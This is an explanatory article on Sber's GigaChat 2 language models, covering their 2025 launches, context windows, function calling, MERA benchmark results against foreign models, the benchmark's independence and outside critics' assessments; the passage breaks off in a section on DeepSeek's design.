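# GigaChat 2: Sber's 2025 language models, the claims made for them and how they were judged

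## What Sber released and what it said had changed

GigaChat 2 is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The Russian bank Sber released the family in March and April 2025. It has three members, Lite, Pro and Max, from the least capable to the most. They power a public chatbot, GigaChat, and a paid service that lets companies build the models into their own software. Sber began testing the chatbot with a closed group in April 2023 and presented it as a Russian alternative to ChatGPT. The work happens at SaluteDevices, a Sber unit in Moscow whose name appears as the models' owner in Sber's *API Reference*, the manual for programmers who send requests to GigaChat from their own code. (An API, or application programming interface, is the connection that carries such requests.)

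### Two launches and three models

Sber launched GigaChat 2 first for business customers, on 13 March 2025. According to *Sber presents new neural network GigaChat 2.0*, a report by the Indian news agency IANS, Sber offered them all three models and kept the first generation running so that companies could try the new models before switching. Andrey Belevtsev, who heads technology development at the bank, said 15,000 outside clients were already using GigaChat. Sber also ranked GigaChat 2 Max above GPT-4o and several other foreign models on Russian-language tasks.

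Sber gave existing customers a rule of thumb that the new Pro matches the old MAX and the new Lite matches the old Pro. Customers satisfied with the old MAX could therefore move down a tier to the new Pro, which Sber said needs less computing power. The rule seems to apply only to the quality of text answers. The first-generation Pro gained the ability to read pictures, handwriting and tables in the chat service in October 2024, according to www1.ru's *GigaChat Pro стал «умнее»* (2024). The new Lite doesn't accept images through the API, according to LiteLLM's *GigaChat*, the documentation of a library that gives programmers one interface to many companies' models.

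Sber also said that the new models were twice as accurate at following instructions and 25 per cent better at answering questions. The first figure is hard to interpret, because a model that already follows more than half of its instructions cannot double its accuracy. Either the old models followed half of the instructions or fewer in Sber's test, or "twice as accurate" means half as many mistakes. IANS's account names no test for either figure.

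On 14 April Sber opened GigaChat 2 to everyone, this time offering only Pro and Max. People could use it for free on the website, in a Telegram bot and in a messenger from the Russian internet company VK, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches updated GigaChat 2.0 neural network for all users*. The messenger, like the model, is called Max.

The April release mostly expanded what a user could put into the chat besides typed text. *GigaChat 2.0*, the agency report as printed in the newspaper Morung Express, has the fullest list. A user could attach a recording of up to 60 minutes and 30 megabytes, and the model would process the sound directly instead of working from a transcript. An hour of audio fits into 30 megabytes only at about 67 kilobits per second, which is enough for speech. Processing sound directly matters for questions about tone, such as Sber's sample request asking what a colleague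 might not have liked in the user's words. The chatbot could also search the web and link to its sources, summarise pages from their addresses, and answer questions about an online video from its soundtrack. Sber also listed image recognition as new, but the old Pro could read images six months earlier, so the change was in accuracy. Songs generated on request could now run to three minutes, and Sber put the model into its smart speakers.

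Lite, the smallest model, is called plain "GigaChat-2" in the API, according to the notes to ai-forever's *pi-gigachat*, an add-on that connects the models to a coding assistant. Sber's researchers also use "GigaChat 2" for the smallest model, while the press used "GigaChat 2.0" for the whole family.

### How much text fits into one query

In March Sber said that a single query could hold nearly 200 A4 pages in 14-point type, up from about 48. Developers measure this capacity in tokens, the pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model reads and writes. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, including the question, any attached documents and the earlier conversation.

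A late 2024 post by Sber's developers, which appeared in English as prog.world's *GigaChat MAX*, gives a figure for converting pages into tokens. It reported that the first-generation MAX averaged 4.085 characters of Russian per token, against 3.571 for the older Pro. At MAX's rate, a window of 128,000 tokens holds about 523,000 characters, or about 2,600 a page over 200 pages. A window of 32,000 tokens holds about 131,000 characters, or about 2,700 a page over 48 pages. The two results are close, as expected if the window grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens. Four times 48 is 192, which would explain the "nearly" in "nearly 200".

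This is an inference, and it assumes that GigaChat 2 splits Russian text into tokens about as efficiently as the old MAX did. Sber's English API reference describes a method for counting the tokens in any text a customer sends, but gives no context window sizes. LiteLLM's documentation lists a window of 128K tokens (K for thousand) for the new Lite, Pro and Max alike. Sber itself gave a context length of 32K tokens for a first-generation GigaChat model, in a description it supplied to MERA, a Russian-language benchmark and public ranking. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks for scoring and comparing models. Russia's AI Alliance, an industry group in which Sber takes part, runs MERA.) Both ends of the estimate therefore have a source, though the source for the upper one is a third party.

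The page counts are rough. When Sber enlarged the old Pro's window fourfold in October 2024, it gave the new limit as 60 pages. If that window was also 32,000 tokens, a page then held about 1,900 characters, and the pages Sber counted in March 2025 held some 40 per cent more. Line spacing alone could explain the difference. Counting a long contract's tokens is a more reliable way to tell whether it will fit.

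Sber has not explained how it lengthened the window of the three commercial models, but the GigaChat team's *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes how it did so for a smaller model with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone may download and run. The team trained this model first on sequences of 8K tokens, then 32K, and finally 128K. Training on long sequences from the start would have taken far more computation, because the number of comparisons between tokens grows with the square of the sequence length.

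A context window is hard to lengthen because of how the model keeps track of word order. Sber's open model uses a common method called rotary position embedding. Each token is represented by lists of numbers. The method splits a list of length *d* into pairs, treats each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotates the arrow by an angle that grows with the token's position. Pair number *i* turns by *b*^(−2*i*/*d*) radians per token, where *b* is a constant called the base. When the model compares two tokens, only the difference between their angles matters, so the comparison depends on how far apart the tokens are. The first pairs turn quickly and capture small distances, while the last turn by little more than 1/*b* radians per token and capture large ones.

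With the base at 10,000, the slowest pair turns by a little under one radian over an 8K window, but over 128K tokens it would make more than two full turns. That would produce angles that did not occur in training, and on that pair a distant token could look like a near one. Sber's team slowed the rotation by raising the base from 10,000 to 300,000 for the 32K stage and to 1.4 million for the 128K stage, where the slowest pair turns by only about a tenth of a radian across the window. A new base also changes the angles that the model has already learned to use, so each increase needs further training.

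The first stage used 9.5 trillion tokens of text, and the two extensions used about 1.8 trillion more. The extensions ran for tens of thousands of training steps, which the team later thought excessive because its evaluations suggested that a few thousand would have been enough. The team tested the result with LongBench, a set of tasks on long texts, and a passkey test, in which the model has to find a short code hidden in up to 128,000 tokens of filler. The paper gives no scores from either test, so it doesn't show how reliably the model finds details in the long documents it can accept.

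### Letting the model use other software

Sber told business customers that they could build better "agents" on GigaChat 2, assistants that work through a task of several steps on their own and, Sber said, can reason. The mechanism underneath is function calling, a model's ability to ask outside software to do something, in a format that the software can execute. It works like this:

1. The programmer sends the model a user's question together with a list of available functions. Each has a name, a description and the details it needs. A weather function, for example, needs a city.
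2. If the model judges that a function would help, it replies with the function's name and the details filled in: the weather function, with the city set to Tokyo.
3. The programmer's own code runs the function. The model itself executes nothing, a division of labour that Yandex's *Function calling in generative models* describes for the models of Sber's Russian rival.
4. The code sends the result ("sunny, 22C") back to the model as a new message, and the model uses it to write an answer or to choose another function.

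An agent essentially repeats this loop until the task is finished. If the functions include search, a calculator and a customer database, the same four steps can handle a complaint or put together a report. The third step is a natural place for safeguards, since the programmer can have the code reject a request or require a person's approval first.

GigaChat allows only one function call at a time, so an agent that needs the weather in two cities must make two calls in turn, where a system with parallel calls could request both at once. The restriction appears in LiteLLM's documentation and in *langchain-gigachat*, the official package that connects GigaChat to LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents. The package lets programmers attach sample requests to a function to show the model how to fill in the details. It is part of GigaChain, Sber's wider collection of such tools, which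 also works with other companies' models. Sber advertised that a team already using LangChain in Python or JavaScript could switch to GigaChat without rewriting its agent from scratch.

None of these features was new in March 2025. A developer's 2024 article on prog.world, *Calling custom functions in the Gigachat API*, described the same kind of function calls when only a preview of the first-generation Pro supported them. Sber claimed that the model itself had improved in GigaChat 2, with more knowledge of mathematics and science and better code, and would therefore choose its steps better. That claim has to be tested, because a list of features cannot show how well the model chooses its steps.

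Companies that did not want to send their data to Sber's cloud could install the models on their own servers. For a bank or a hospital, this may matter more than any score, because customer records stay on its premises. The option was still available well after the launch. A December 2025 leaflet from the Russian software company Astra lists GigaChat 2 Lite among the models it installs on clients' premises. In May 2026 Sber's leasing arm signed its first contract for servers with a GigaChat model already installed, a 36-month deal with a large property developer, according to www1.ru's *Sber launches AI servers for lease* (2026). Such customers use the model under Sber's licence, and its weights are not open.

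### What Sber did not disclose

Sber has not said how large Lite, Pro and Max are, what text it trained them on, or how it trained them. Developers describe the models they submit to MERA, but in the entries for MERA's *GigaChat 2 Max* (2025) and *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025), Sber left the fields for training method and training data blank and gave the licence as proprietary. The only hint about training is the tag SFT, for supervised fine-tuning, which means that Sber trained the models on example answers at some stage, as nearly every chatbot developer does.

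Sber disclosed a little more about its earlier models. In the MERA entry for *GigaChat Lite*, a 2024 model, it gave a size of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) and a window of 8,192 tokens. It described the later first-generation model with the 32K window as a mixture of experts with 3 billion active parameters. A mixture of experts uses only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. The entries for GigaChat 2 Max and Pro have neither a parameter count nor the mixture-of-experts tag, but the missing tag is only weak evidence that Sber had dropped the design.

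*GigaChat Family* came out in June 2025, after both launches, and includes test scores for GigaChat 2, but it describes the architecture and training of only the small open model. That model has 20 billion parameters, of which about 3.3 billion are active for any one token. Most of its 28 layers contain 64 specialised blocks, called experts, a router that picks a few of them for each token, and two more experts that are always active. In the team's experiments, this design trained twice as fast as a conventional model of similar size and answered with 40 per cent less delay. Web pages, the largest part of the training data, are 64 per cent English and 26 per cent Russian. Of the roughly 250,000 examples used in the later training of the first chat version, 16 per cent deal with functions and APIs, which agents depend on.

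The team says this is the design of the family's "initial version", so it belongs to the first generation. GigaChat 2 Lite may well have a similar design, since the two models score close together on MERA, 0.512 for the open model and 0.541 for Lite. But Sber has not said so, and there is even less evidence about Pro and Max. The team acknowledges that outsiders cannot replicate its results for the commercial models because the data behind them is closed. Sber also keeps updating the models behind the API, and the paper's scores are for GigaChat 2 as it stood in March 2025.

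## Sber's case that GigaChat 2 Max matched the leading foreign models

At the business launch on 13 March 2025, Sber said GigaChat 2 Max ranked first among AI models on MERA. According to the announcement as IANS carried it, Max was also better than four foreign models at answering factual questions in Russian, keeping to a required format, writing code and the exact sciences. The four were GPT-4o from the American company OpenAI, LLaMA 70B from Meta, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Sber added that the new models equalled or surpassed the world's best in both Russian and English on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

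Belevtsev, the head of technology, made the general claim more carefully. He said that the model was at the level of the world's best and outperformed "most of them" in Russian, which could be true even if Max ranked third or fourth. He also called strong Russian models "strategically important for any company operating in Russia". Presumably he meant that a company that builds its customer service on a foreign provider's model has to send data abroad, and the provider may withdraw. A domestic model that is about as good would let the company avoid both problems with little loss of quality.

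For this argument to hold, Max only has to roughly match the foreign models. Its weakness is that DeepSeek-V3, Qwen2.5 and LLaMA 70B all have open weights, so a Russian company could run them on its own servers, and no foreign supplier could switch them off. Sber would have to reply that Max is better in Russian, or easier to run and support. Much therefore depends on the comparisons between the models. IANS's account gives no scores for them, but MERA publishes its results task by task, and Sber's researchers published their own figures in June 2025.

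### How MERA produces a ranking

Fenogenova, Chervyakov, Martynov and colleagues (2024) introduced the benchmark in their paper *MERA*. It had 21 tasks covering 10 skills. By the time Sber entered GigaChat 2, 15 tasks counted towards the total score. They include the Russian-language paper of the national school-leaving exam (USE), quiz-show questions (CheGeKa), school science, short Python functions and a broad knowledge test called MaMuRAMu. In RWSD, the model must work out what a pronoun refers to. In ruModAr, it sees a few sums with an altered rule, such as adding one to every result, and must apply the rule to a new sum. Another eight tasks, with public answers, appear on each model's page but don't affect its total score.

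The published scores fit a simple formula. Some tasks have two or three metrics, which MERA averages into one task score *s*. The total is then the plain average of the 15 task scores:

*T* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₅) / 15

The total on Max's page, 0.670, is the average of its task scores, which add up to 10.06. Averaging also reproduces the totals of GigaChat 2 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model. Every task has equal weight, so a lead of 0.15 on one task adds 0.01 to the total, whether the task is an exam in Russian or a puzzle about strings of letters.

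MERA scores results that participants submit, and a participant can be the model's own developer, as Sber was for GigaChat 2. The participant sees the score privately, and MERA adds it to the public ranking only if the participant asks. A developer can therefore withhold a disappointing score. Because the ranking also leaves out models that nobody has entered, "first among AI models" on MERA means first among the models listed that day.

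MERA uses the same wording of each task for every model. It also recommends a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives with every task. Under the prompt in Sber's entry, the model must give only the answer, without explanation, apology or dialogue. It must answer a sum with only the number and a multiple-choice question with a single character.

That makes scoring easier, but it also prevents a model from writing out the steps of a calculation and using each one to produce the next. This probably lowered Max's score on LCS, which asks for the length of the longest sequence of letters that two strings share. Max scored 0.15. Other models faced the same restriction. The Russian testing site llmarena.ru used an identical system prompt when it entered Gemini 1.5 Pro and a DeepSeek model, and they scored only 0.244 and 0.236 on LCS.

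### Where Max led and where it trailed

In *GigaChat Family*, Sber's own researchers put three foreign models above Max. The table gives their totals with four of the task scores.

| Model | Total | ruModAr | USE | RWSD | MaMuRAMu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.852 | 0.942 | 0.701 | 0.835 | 0.796 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.682 | 0.919 | 0.536 | 0.788 | 0.890 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.677 | 0.718 | 0.499 | 0.612 | 0.882 |
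| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.675 | 0.707 | 0.433 | 0.627 | 0.868 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | 0.670 | 0.963 | 0.581 | 0.642 | 0.864 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | 0.649 | 0.943 | 0.534 | 0.665 | 0.831 |
| GPT-4o | 0.642 | 0.729 | 0.457 | 0.496 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.601 | 0.665 | 0.320 | 0.715 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 0.590 | 0.573 | 0.357 | 0.677 | 0.868 |

Max clearly beat GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. It also beat a Llama model several times the size of the 70B version Sber had named, but lost to DeepSeek V3 by 0.007. Sber claimed at launch that Max outperformed these models "across multiple metrics". This loose claim holds even for DeepSeek, which scored lower than Max on ruModAr, USE and RWSD.

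The new models clearly improved on Sber's earlier work. The first-generation MAX scored 0.588 overall on MERA in October 2024, and the new Max scored 0.082 higher less than five months later. More than a third of that gain came from the coding task. GigaChat 2 Pro also comfortably beat the old MAX, though Sber had promised customers only that the two would match.

Max's 0.028 lead over GPT-4o in total score came from three tasks. ruModAr contributed 0.016, RWSD 0.010 and USE 0.008. These add up to 0.034, so GPT-4o was slightly ahead on the other 12 tasks combined.

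The ruModAr result is weak evidence of general ability. Sber's small open model scored 0.853 on it, well above GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and the 405-billion-parameter Llama. On ruMultiAr, which tests ordinary multi-step arithmetic, Max scored 0.476 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.507. Sber's models seem unusually good at the kind of exercise in ruModAr, perhaps because their training included similar ones. Without ruModAr, Max would average 0.650 over the remaining 14 tasks and Gemini 0.673.

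USE is better evidence for Sber. MERA publishes the score for each question number, and in the exam's format questions 9 to 21 cover spelling and punctuation, which Russian offices need for their letters. Max averaged 0.44 on these questions, much better than Gemini 1.5 Pro's 0.14 and the 0.19 of DeepSeek-V3-0324, an update of DeepSeek-V3. It did somewhat worse than both on questions 22 to 26, which are about a passage of text, averaging 0.51 against their 0.63 and 0.64.

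Sber's researchers saw room for improvement on RWSD and MaMuRAMu, but Max's shortfall was larger on RWSD. There it scored 0.146 below Claude and also trailed Qwen2.5, Llama and the smaller GigaChat 2 Pro, though it beat GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek. On MaMuRAMu the leading models' scores were so close that Max's 0.026 deficit to Claude lowered its total score by less than 0.002.

An oddity in the scoring probably lowered Max's score by more than that. On ruOpenBookQA, a set of simple science questions with four options each, Max got 94.8 per cent right and Gemini 95.0 per cent. MERA averages this accuracy with a second metric, macro F1, on which Max scored 0.761 and Gemini 0.95. Macro F1 is the average of separate scores for each answer letter. If a model replies even once with something other than the four letters, the scoring software can count that reply as a fifth letter, score it zero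 and average over five. Four fifths of 0.948 is 0.758, so a single stray reply would explain nearly all of Max's shortfall on macro F1.

Sber's researchers mention a censorship filter in the API, and a blocked answer would be a stray reply of this kind. Max's results on ruHateSpeech, a two-option task that doesn't count towards the total, suggest blocking more strongly. Max scored zero on the items about LGBT people, where guessing would get about half right and Gemini and DeepSeek-V3-0324 both scored 0.882. This explanation is an inference from the published numbers, but if it is right, Max's total without the penalty would have been 0.677, ahead of Gemini and level with DeepSeek V3. However, a customer whose question is blocked gets no answer, and it's not obvious that a benchmark should ignore that.

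### Whether Max was first on the day

Sber created its MERA entry for Max on 12 March 2025, the day before the launch. By 24 April, the model was seventh on MERA. It could have ranked first on 13 March if all six models above it were added after that date.

The dates support this for two of them. MERA's *Gemini 1.5 Pro* (2025) shows that llmarena.ru submitted Google's model on 18 March, five days after the launch. MERA's *DeepSeek-V3-0324* (2025) shows that llmarena.ru submitted that model on 8 April, and lists it in sixth place with a total of 0.674. DeepSeek released the model on 24 March, after Sber had made its claim, according to *DeepSeek-V3 (Mar 2025)* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models.

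Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the "DeepSeek V3" in Sber's table are the difficult cases. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February, according to Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, so someone could have entered it in time. The DeepSeek row is not the March update, because its task scores differ. It scored 0.718 on ruModAr, for example, while the update scored 0.812. It may well be the original DeepSeek-V3, available since 26 December 2024 according to Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3*. *GigaChat Family* doesn't give the date of either entry. If both entries and the other two models above Max went up after 13 March, Sber was right on the day and lost the lead within six weeks. The known dates make this plausible but don't prove it. If any of the four was already there, the claim was wrong when Sber made it.

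In the model card for GigaChat 3.1 Ultra, a successor, Sber gives DeepSeek V3-0324 a MERA total of 0.677. MERA lists that version at 0.674 and its other DeepSeek entry at 0.677, so Sber may have copied the wrong row. The card also gives GigaChat 2 Max 0.663 instead of 0.670. Sber doesn't explain this change, which could come from a new run or an update to the model.

Whatever the cause, two figures from Sber for a model of the same name differ by as much as Max and DeepSeek V3 do in the table above, so differences of this size are too small to support much of a ranking. It is safer to say that DeepSeek V3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Max were about level on MERA in spring 2025, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet a little ahead and GPT-4o behind. This is close to what Belevtsev said, but weaker than the claim that Max came "first".

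### Facts, formats and the exact sciences

Sber's more specific claims are harder to check, because *GigaChat Family* mostly tests them against unsuitable models. Outside MERA, it compares Max with Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and T-Lite, a Russian model of similar size. These small models are fair comparisons for Sber's open model, but a flagship should beat them, and Max did on nearly every test. That table does not include GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.

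| Test | What it measures | GigaChat 2 Max | Best of the three small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Russian | knowledge in 57 subjects | 0.805 | 0.632 |
| MMLU, English | the same, in English | 0.860 | 0.718 |
| MMLU Pro | harder questions, in English | 0.667 | 0.565 |
| RUBQ | factual questions in Russian | 0.723 | 0.583 |
| IFEval | keeping to explicit instructions | 0.899 | 0.819 |
| GSM8K | school word problems | 0.956 | 0.895 |
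| MATH | competition problems | 0.773 | 0.704 |

RUBQ is the most direct test of the claim about factual questions, and its results show a benefit from training on Russian. Even Sber's small open model scored 0.688 in its later version, above all three rivals and above GigaChat 2 Pro. But the claim was about DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o. On the later model card, DeepSeek V3-0324 scored 0.787 on RUBQ and Max scored 0.747. The DeepSeek model also led on MMLU, 0.839 to 0.800 in Russian and 0.882 to 0.860 in English. It came out eleven days after Sber's launch, so these results don't refute what Sber said about the original DeepSeek-V3, but they do show how soon the claim stopped being useful to a buyer.

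On CheGeKa, MERA's set of quiz questions, Max averaged 0.379, behind Gemini 1.5 Pro at 0.582 and DeepSeek-V3-0324 at 0.487. It also did worse than the first-generation MAX, which had scored 0.433. GPT-4o was slightly ahead of Max on MaMuRAMu. Max may have answered factual questions better than all four rivals on some other test that Sber had in mind, but the scores Sber has published since don't support such a general claim.

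The IFEval score of 0.899 is the best support for Sber's claim about format, and it is a strong result. IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. But the test is in English, and Sber's announcement was about work in Russian, such as preparing legal documents to a client's specification.

Max's results in the exact sciences were mixed. It scored 0.996 on ruWorldTree, a set of elementary science questions, where Gemini scored 0.990. On MathLogicQA, which tests mathematics and logic, Max nearly tied with Gemini (0.815 to 0.818), but both were well behind DeepSeek-V3-0324 (0.864). In MERA's subject breakdown of its Russian version of MMLU, Max beat both models in conceptual physics but trailed them in college physics and college mathematics. In college physics, where questions are more likely to need a calculation, it scored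 0.700 against 0.811 for Gemini and 0.856 for the DeepSeek model. In college mathematics it scored 0.700 against 0.760 and 0.750. Sber's claim that Max was "more proficient in the exact sciences" than its foreign counterparts looks doubtful at university level, and later mathematics tests also counted against the claim.

### How independent MERA is

The announcement called MERA independent, although Sber belongs to the alliance that runs it. Two Sber units, SberDevices and Sber AI, are the first partners thanked on MERA's code page. Some of the people who designed MERA also later helped to prepare or assess GigaChat. Alena Fenogenova, the lead author of the MERA paper, coordinated the research for *GigaChat Family* and worked on its evaluation, and Nikita Savushkin contributed to both papers.

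Several facts make MERA more credible. The correct answers to its 15 main tasks are private, so it is difficult to train a model to repeat them. The code and prompts are public, and each entry records the settings used to produce its scores. Yandex and the telecoms company MTS, which have competing models, are also partners and would have little reason to tolerate a test that favoured Sber. Most tellingly, within six weeks, six other models ranked above Sber's.

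No evidence suggests that anyone tampered with the scores. But insiders know which skills a benchmark rewards and how answers should be presented, so they can prepare a model without seeing the answer key. The ruModAr scores are what one would expect from such preparation, but they don't prove an insider advantage, since anyone can study the published tasks. Because Sber helped to build the benchmark, it is more accurate to call it "shared by the Russian industry" than "independent", though a shared benchmark is still useful.

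### Why the ranking no longer exists in that form

GigaChat 2 fell quickly down the list as newer models arrived. According to MERA, Pro was ninth on 23 May 2025 and 38th a year later with the same score. In April 2026 a model passed the human total of 0.852, which had seemed distant in Sber's table. MERA's *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026) gives the model's score as 0.862.

On 1 September 2026 the AI Alliance replaced all the text tests. MERA (2026) explained that the best models now matched or beat people on several of the old tasks, and that the gaps between these models had become too narrow to be informative. The new version, MERA Text 2.0, has 12 tests in four categories: understanding people, Russian language and culture, the skills agents need, and reasoning. Even the questions are now private, which should make it harder to prepare a model for a specific test. MERA also bans prompts tailored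 to a particular model.

MERA also now combines the scores within each category using a geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. One very low score reduces this more than it would a plain average. If MERA had combined the old 15 tasks this way, Max would have scored 0.611 and Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.633. Gemini's lead would have grown from 0.005 to 0.022, because Max's worst results, on LCS and the quiz questions, were well below Gemini's on the same tasks.

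## What outside observers concluded

Outside observers already thought poorly of GigaChat when Sber launched the second generation, but they were judging older models. In January 2025, Ben Dubow's Moscow Times opinion piece *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025) discussed the first-generation MAX, which had scored 80 per cent on MMLU, a 57-subject exam. Dubow pointed out that American models had done as well more than a year earlier and were now learning to reason in written steps, so the gap was growing.

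Business Insider published a similar article in early March, about a week before the launch of GigaChat 2. According to the summary in Best of AI's *While the US and China compete for AI dominance* (2025), the article called GigaChat MAX "unremarkable" and reported that the model ranked low on a Russian-language LLM Arena, where people choose between two models' answers, and did not appear in English-language rankings.

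Dubow wrote that MAX had 20 billion parameters and a context window of 131k tokens. These figures don't seem to be MAX's, but they match Sber's small open model, as described in *GigaChat-20B-A3B-base*. Sber compared that model with Google's Gemma 9B, which beat it on the Russian version of MMLU by 62.6 per cent to 58.4. Dubow took a remark by Sber's developers about overtaking Gemma after more training as a "veiled admission" that MAX was weak in Russian, but the remark fits the small model much better. The 80 per cent score on MMLU can't be the small model's, which was 63, so the article appears to combine two models. This doesn't affect Dubow's main point, which depends on when MAX reached 80 per cent, not on its size.

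### Jack Clark's assessment

Jack Clark reviewed GigaChat 2 in June 2025, when he discussed Sber's paper in *Import AI 417*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research. Clark co-founded Anthropic, a competitor whose Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest total score of any model in the paper's MERA table.

Clark found the open models "significantly poorer" than Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1. He was suspicious of the closed models because their coding scores were so much higher than the open model's. But he was inclined to believe the MERA result, which put Max slightly behind Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, because he would have expected them to be ahead. He concluded that the frontier of AI was still a contest between the United States and China. He wrote that if GigaChat was typical of Russian models, Russia would not be competitive at the frontier and would struggle even among small open models.

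His judgement of the open model is fair for mathematics, code and following instructions, but less fair for common-sense reasoning. On WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a word in a sentence refers to, the open model scored 0.762, against 0.636 for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and 0.624 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It also uses less than half as many parameters per token as either of them.

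Other evidence supports Clark's conclusion about Russia better than the scores of a single model family can. According to bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026), four American technology companies planned capital spending of at least $635 billion for 2026, while all Russian developers together had at most $2.5 billion for AI hardware. In *How Russia is losing the AI race*, written for the independent business outlet The Bell, Peter Mironenko described a shortage of graphics processors and the departure of senior engineers, some of them to OpenAI. Valery Babushkin, who writes on machine learning, told The Bell that Russia was "about a generation and a half" behind.

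Aleksei Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blamed Russia's weak position in AI on weak property rights and courts, and described GigaChat as a niche product for the domestic market, particularly the state. None of these writers sells a rival model. Still, Sber needs only rough parity with foreign models to make its case to Russian companies.

### Was Max's coding score too good?

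Clark's suspicion came from the scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. The model is given a function's name and description and writes the code, which passes if it gives the right results on a set of tests. Sber's open model passed 37.8% of the exercises and GigaChat 2 Max passed 87.1%, which Clark called "an improbably big jump".

These are two models from different generations, so it is less improbable than it would be for one model after some extra training. The open model's score is the unusual one. In the same table in *GigaChat Family*, the small Qwen2.5, which anyone can download and test, scored 0.854. Max solved only about three more exercises, which is hardly suspicious for a flagship.

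The open model was bad at code. It also scored 0.441 on MBPP, another set of short Python problems, where Qwen scored 0.820 and Max 0.894. Code made up only 4 per cent of the examples in the open model's later training. Sber's next small open model, GigaChat 3 Lightning, uses only 1.8 billion parameters per token, yet it scored 0.695 on HumanEval+, which applies stricter tests to the HumanEval exercises. That score comes from *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, published by salute-developers, Sber's account on a code-sharing site. The jump is smaller than the one Clark questioned, but still large for two small models, and Sber published the weights of both.

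Although smaller, GigaChat 2 Pro beat Max on HumanEval by 0.915 to 0.871, or 150 exercises to 143. With so few exercises, a score can easily move by two or three percentage points by chance, and HumanEval has probably become too easy to separate strong models reliably. On MBPP, Max led Pro by 0.894 to 0.862. Max's HumanEval score held up when Sber measured it again for the later GigaChat 3.1 Ultra model card, at 0.860, or two exercises fewer, but it trailed DeepSeek V3-0324, which scored 0.933.

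The result on ruHumanEval, MERA's Russian version of the exercises, is harder to explain. In Sber's March 2025 entry, Max solved only 50.2% of them at the first attempt. Stricter testing explains part of the drop, because MERA takes its test cases from the research behind HumanEval+, on which Sber reports 78.1% for Max.

The required format probably explains much of the rest. In MERA's task, the model had to continue a function from where the prompt stopped, with the correct indentation. The settings in Sber's entry cut off an answer as soon as a new line began with "def", "class", "if", "print" or a comment sign. Chat models often repeat the whole function, including the line that begins with "def", so a rule like this can discard a correct solution. In its system prompt, Sber told Max to write the code immediately, indented as a continuation of the function.

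Other models' scores show how much such details can matter. GPT-4o scored 0.458 on this version of the test, below Max. GPT-5.2, a much later and stronger OpenAI model, scored 0.076 on MERA. It can write short Python functions, so its low score must come mainly from the testing procedure.

*MERA Code* (Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues, 2025) corrected some of these problems by rewriting the prompts, improving the software that finds the code in an answer, and allowing longer answers. In its July 2025 run, GPT-4o rose to 0.537 and Max to 0.530, making them practically equal on these exercises.

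HumanEval has been public since 2021, so Max might also have scored well because it had seen the exercises in training. MERA can check for this with ruCodeEval, a private set of 164 newly written exercises of the same difficulty. A model that had memorised HumanEval should do better on the public ruHumanEval, because a memorised solution works whatever language the description is in. Max scored 0.502 on ruHumanEval and 0.505 on ruCodeEval in March, then 0.530 and 0.537 in July. Sber may have trained it on similar exercises, which would help on both sets, but there is no sign that it memorised HumanEval.

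MERA Code also covers larger programming jobs. It has 11 tasks in eight programming languages, and Max scored 0.346 overall, fifth among the 12 models in the paper. In RealCode, models write missing functions in real Python projects, and the functions are checked with each project's own tests. In JavaTestGen, models must write working tests for Java code, and in CodeCorrectness they predict whether a given test will run successfully.

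| Model | Total | ruHumanEval | RealCode | JavaTestGen | CodeCorrectness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.377 | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.344 | 0.660 |
| GPT-4o | 0.377 | 0.537 | 0.324 | 0.370 | 0.666 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.356 | 0.604 | 0.388 | 0.211 | 0.404 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 0.347 | 0.392 | 0.363 | 0.269 | 0.714 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | 0.346 | 0.530 | 0.332 | 0.137 | 0.680 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.285 | 0.157 | 0.362 | 0.189 | 0.702 |

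At launch Sber claimed that Max wrote better code than GPT-4o and Qwen2.5. Max did slightly better than GPT-4o on RealCode but much worse on JavaTestGen, and lost overall. Its lead over Qwen2.5-72B is less solid than the totals suggest. Max was far ahead on ruHumanEval and ruCodeEval, but Qwen did better on six of the other nine tasks. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen solved 16 per cent of the Russian exercises, while the 7-billion-parameter version solved 85 per cent of the English ones, so the larger model was probably still having trouble with the format.

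These results come from people close to Sber. MERA Code has 23 authors, eleven of whom work at Sber AI, and Chervyakov also contributed to *GigaChat Family*. But they had no reason to understate Max's ability, and their figures don't support Sber's claim. Clark was right to doubt that Max was exceptional at code, although the gap he pointed to was poor evidence for that doubt.

### DeepSeek's design and DeepSeek's weights

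Dubow wrote that DeepSeek's code "forms the basis for MAX", while Sber says it trained its models from scratch. Both statements could be true if Sber borrowed DeepSeek's design but not its weights. A language model's design, written as program code, determines how many layers it has and how text passes through them. The weights come from training, so a developer who borrows only the design must still do all the training. Borrowing the weights gives a developer a working model to adapt, at a small fraction of the cost.

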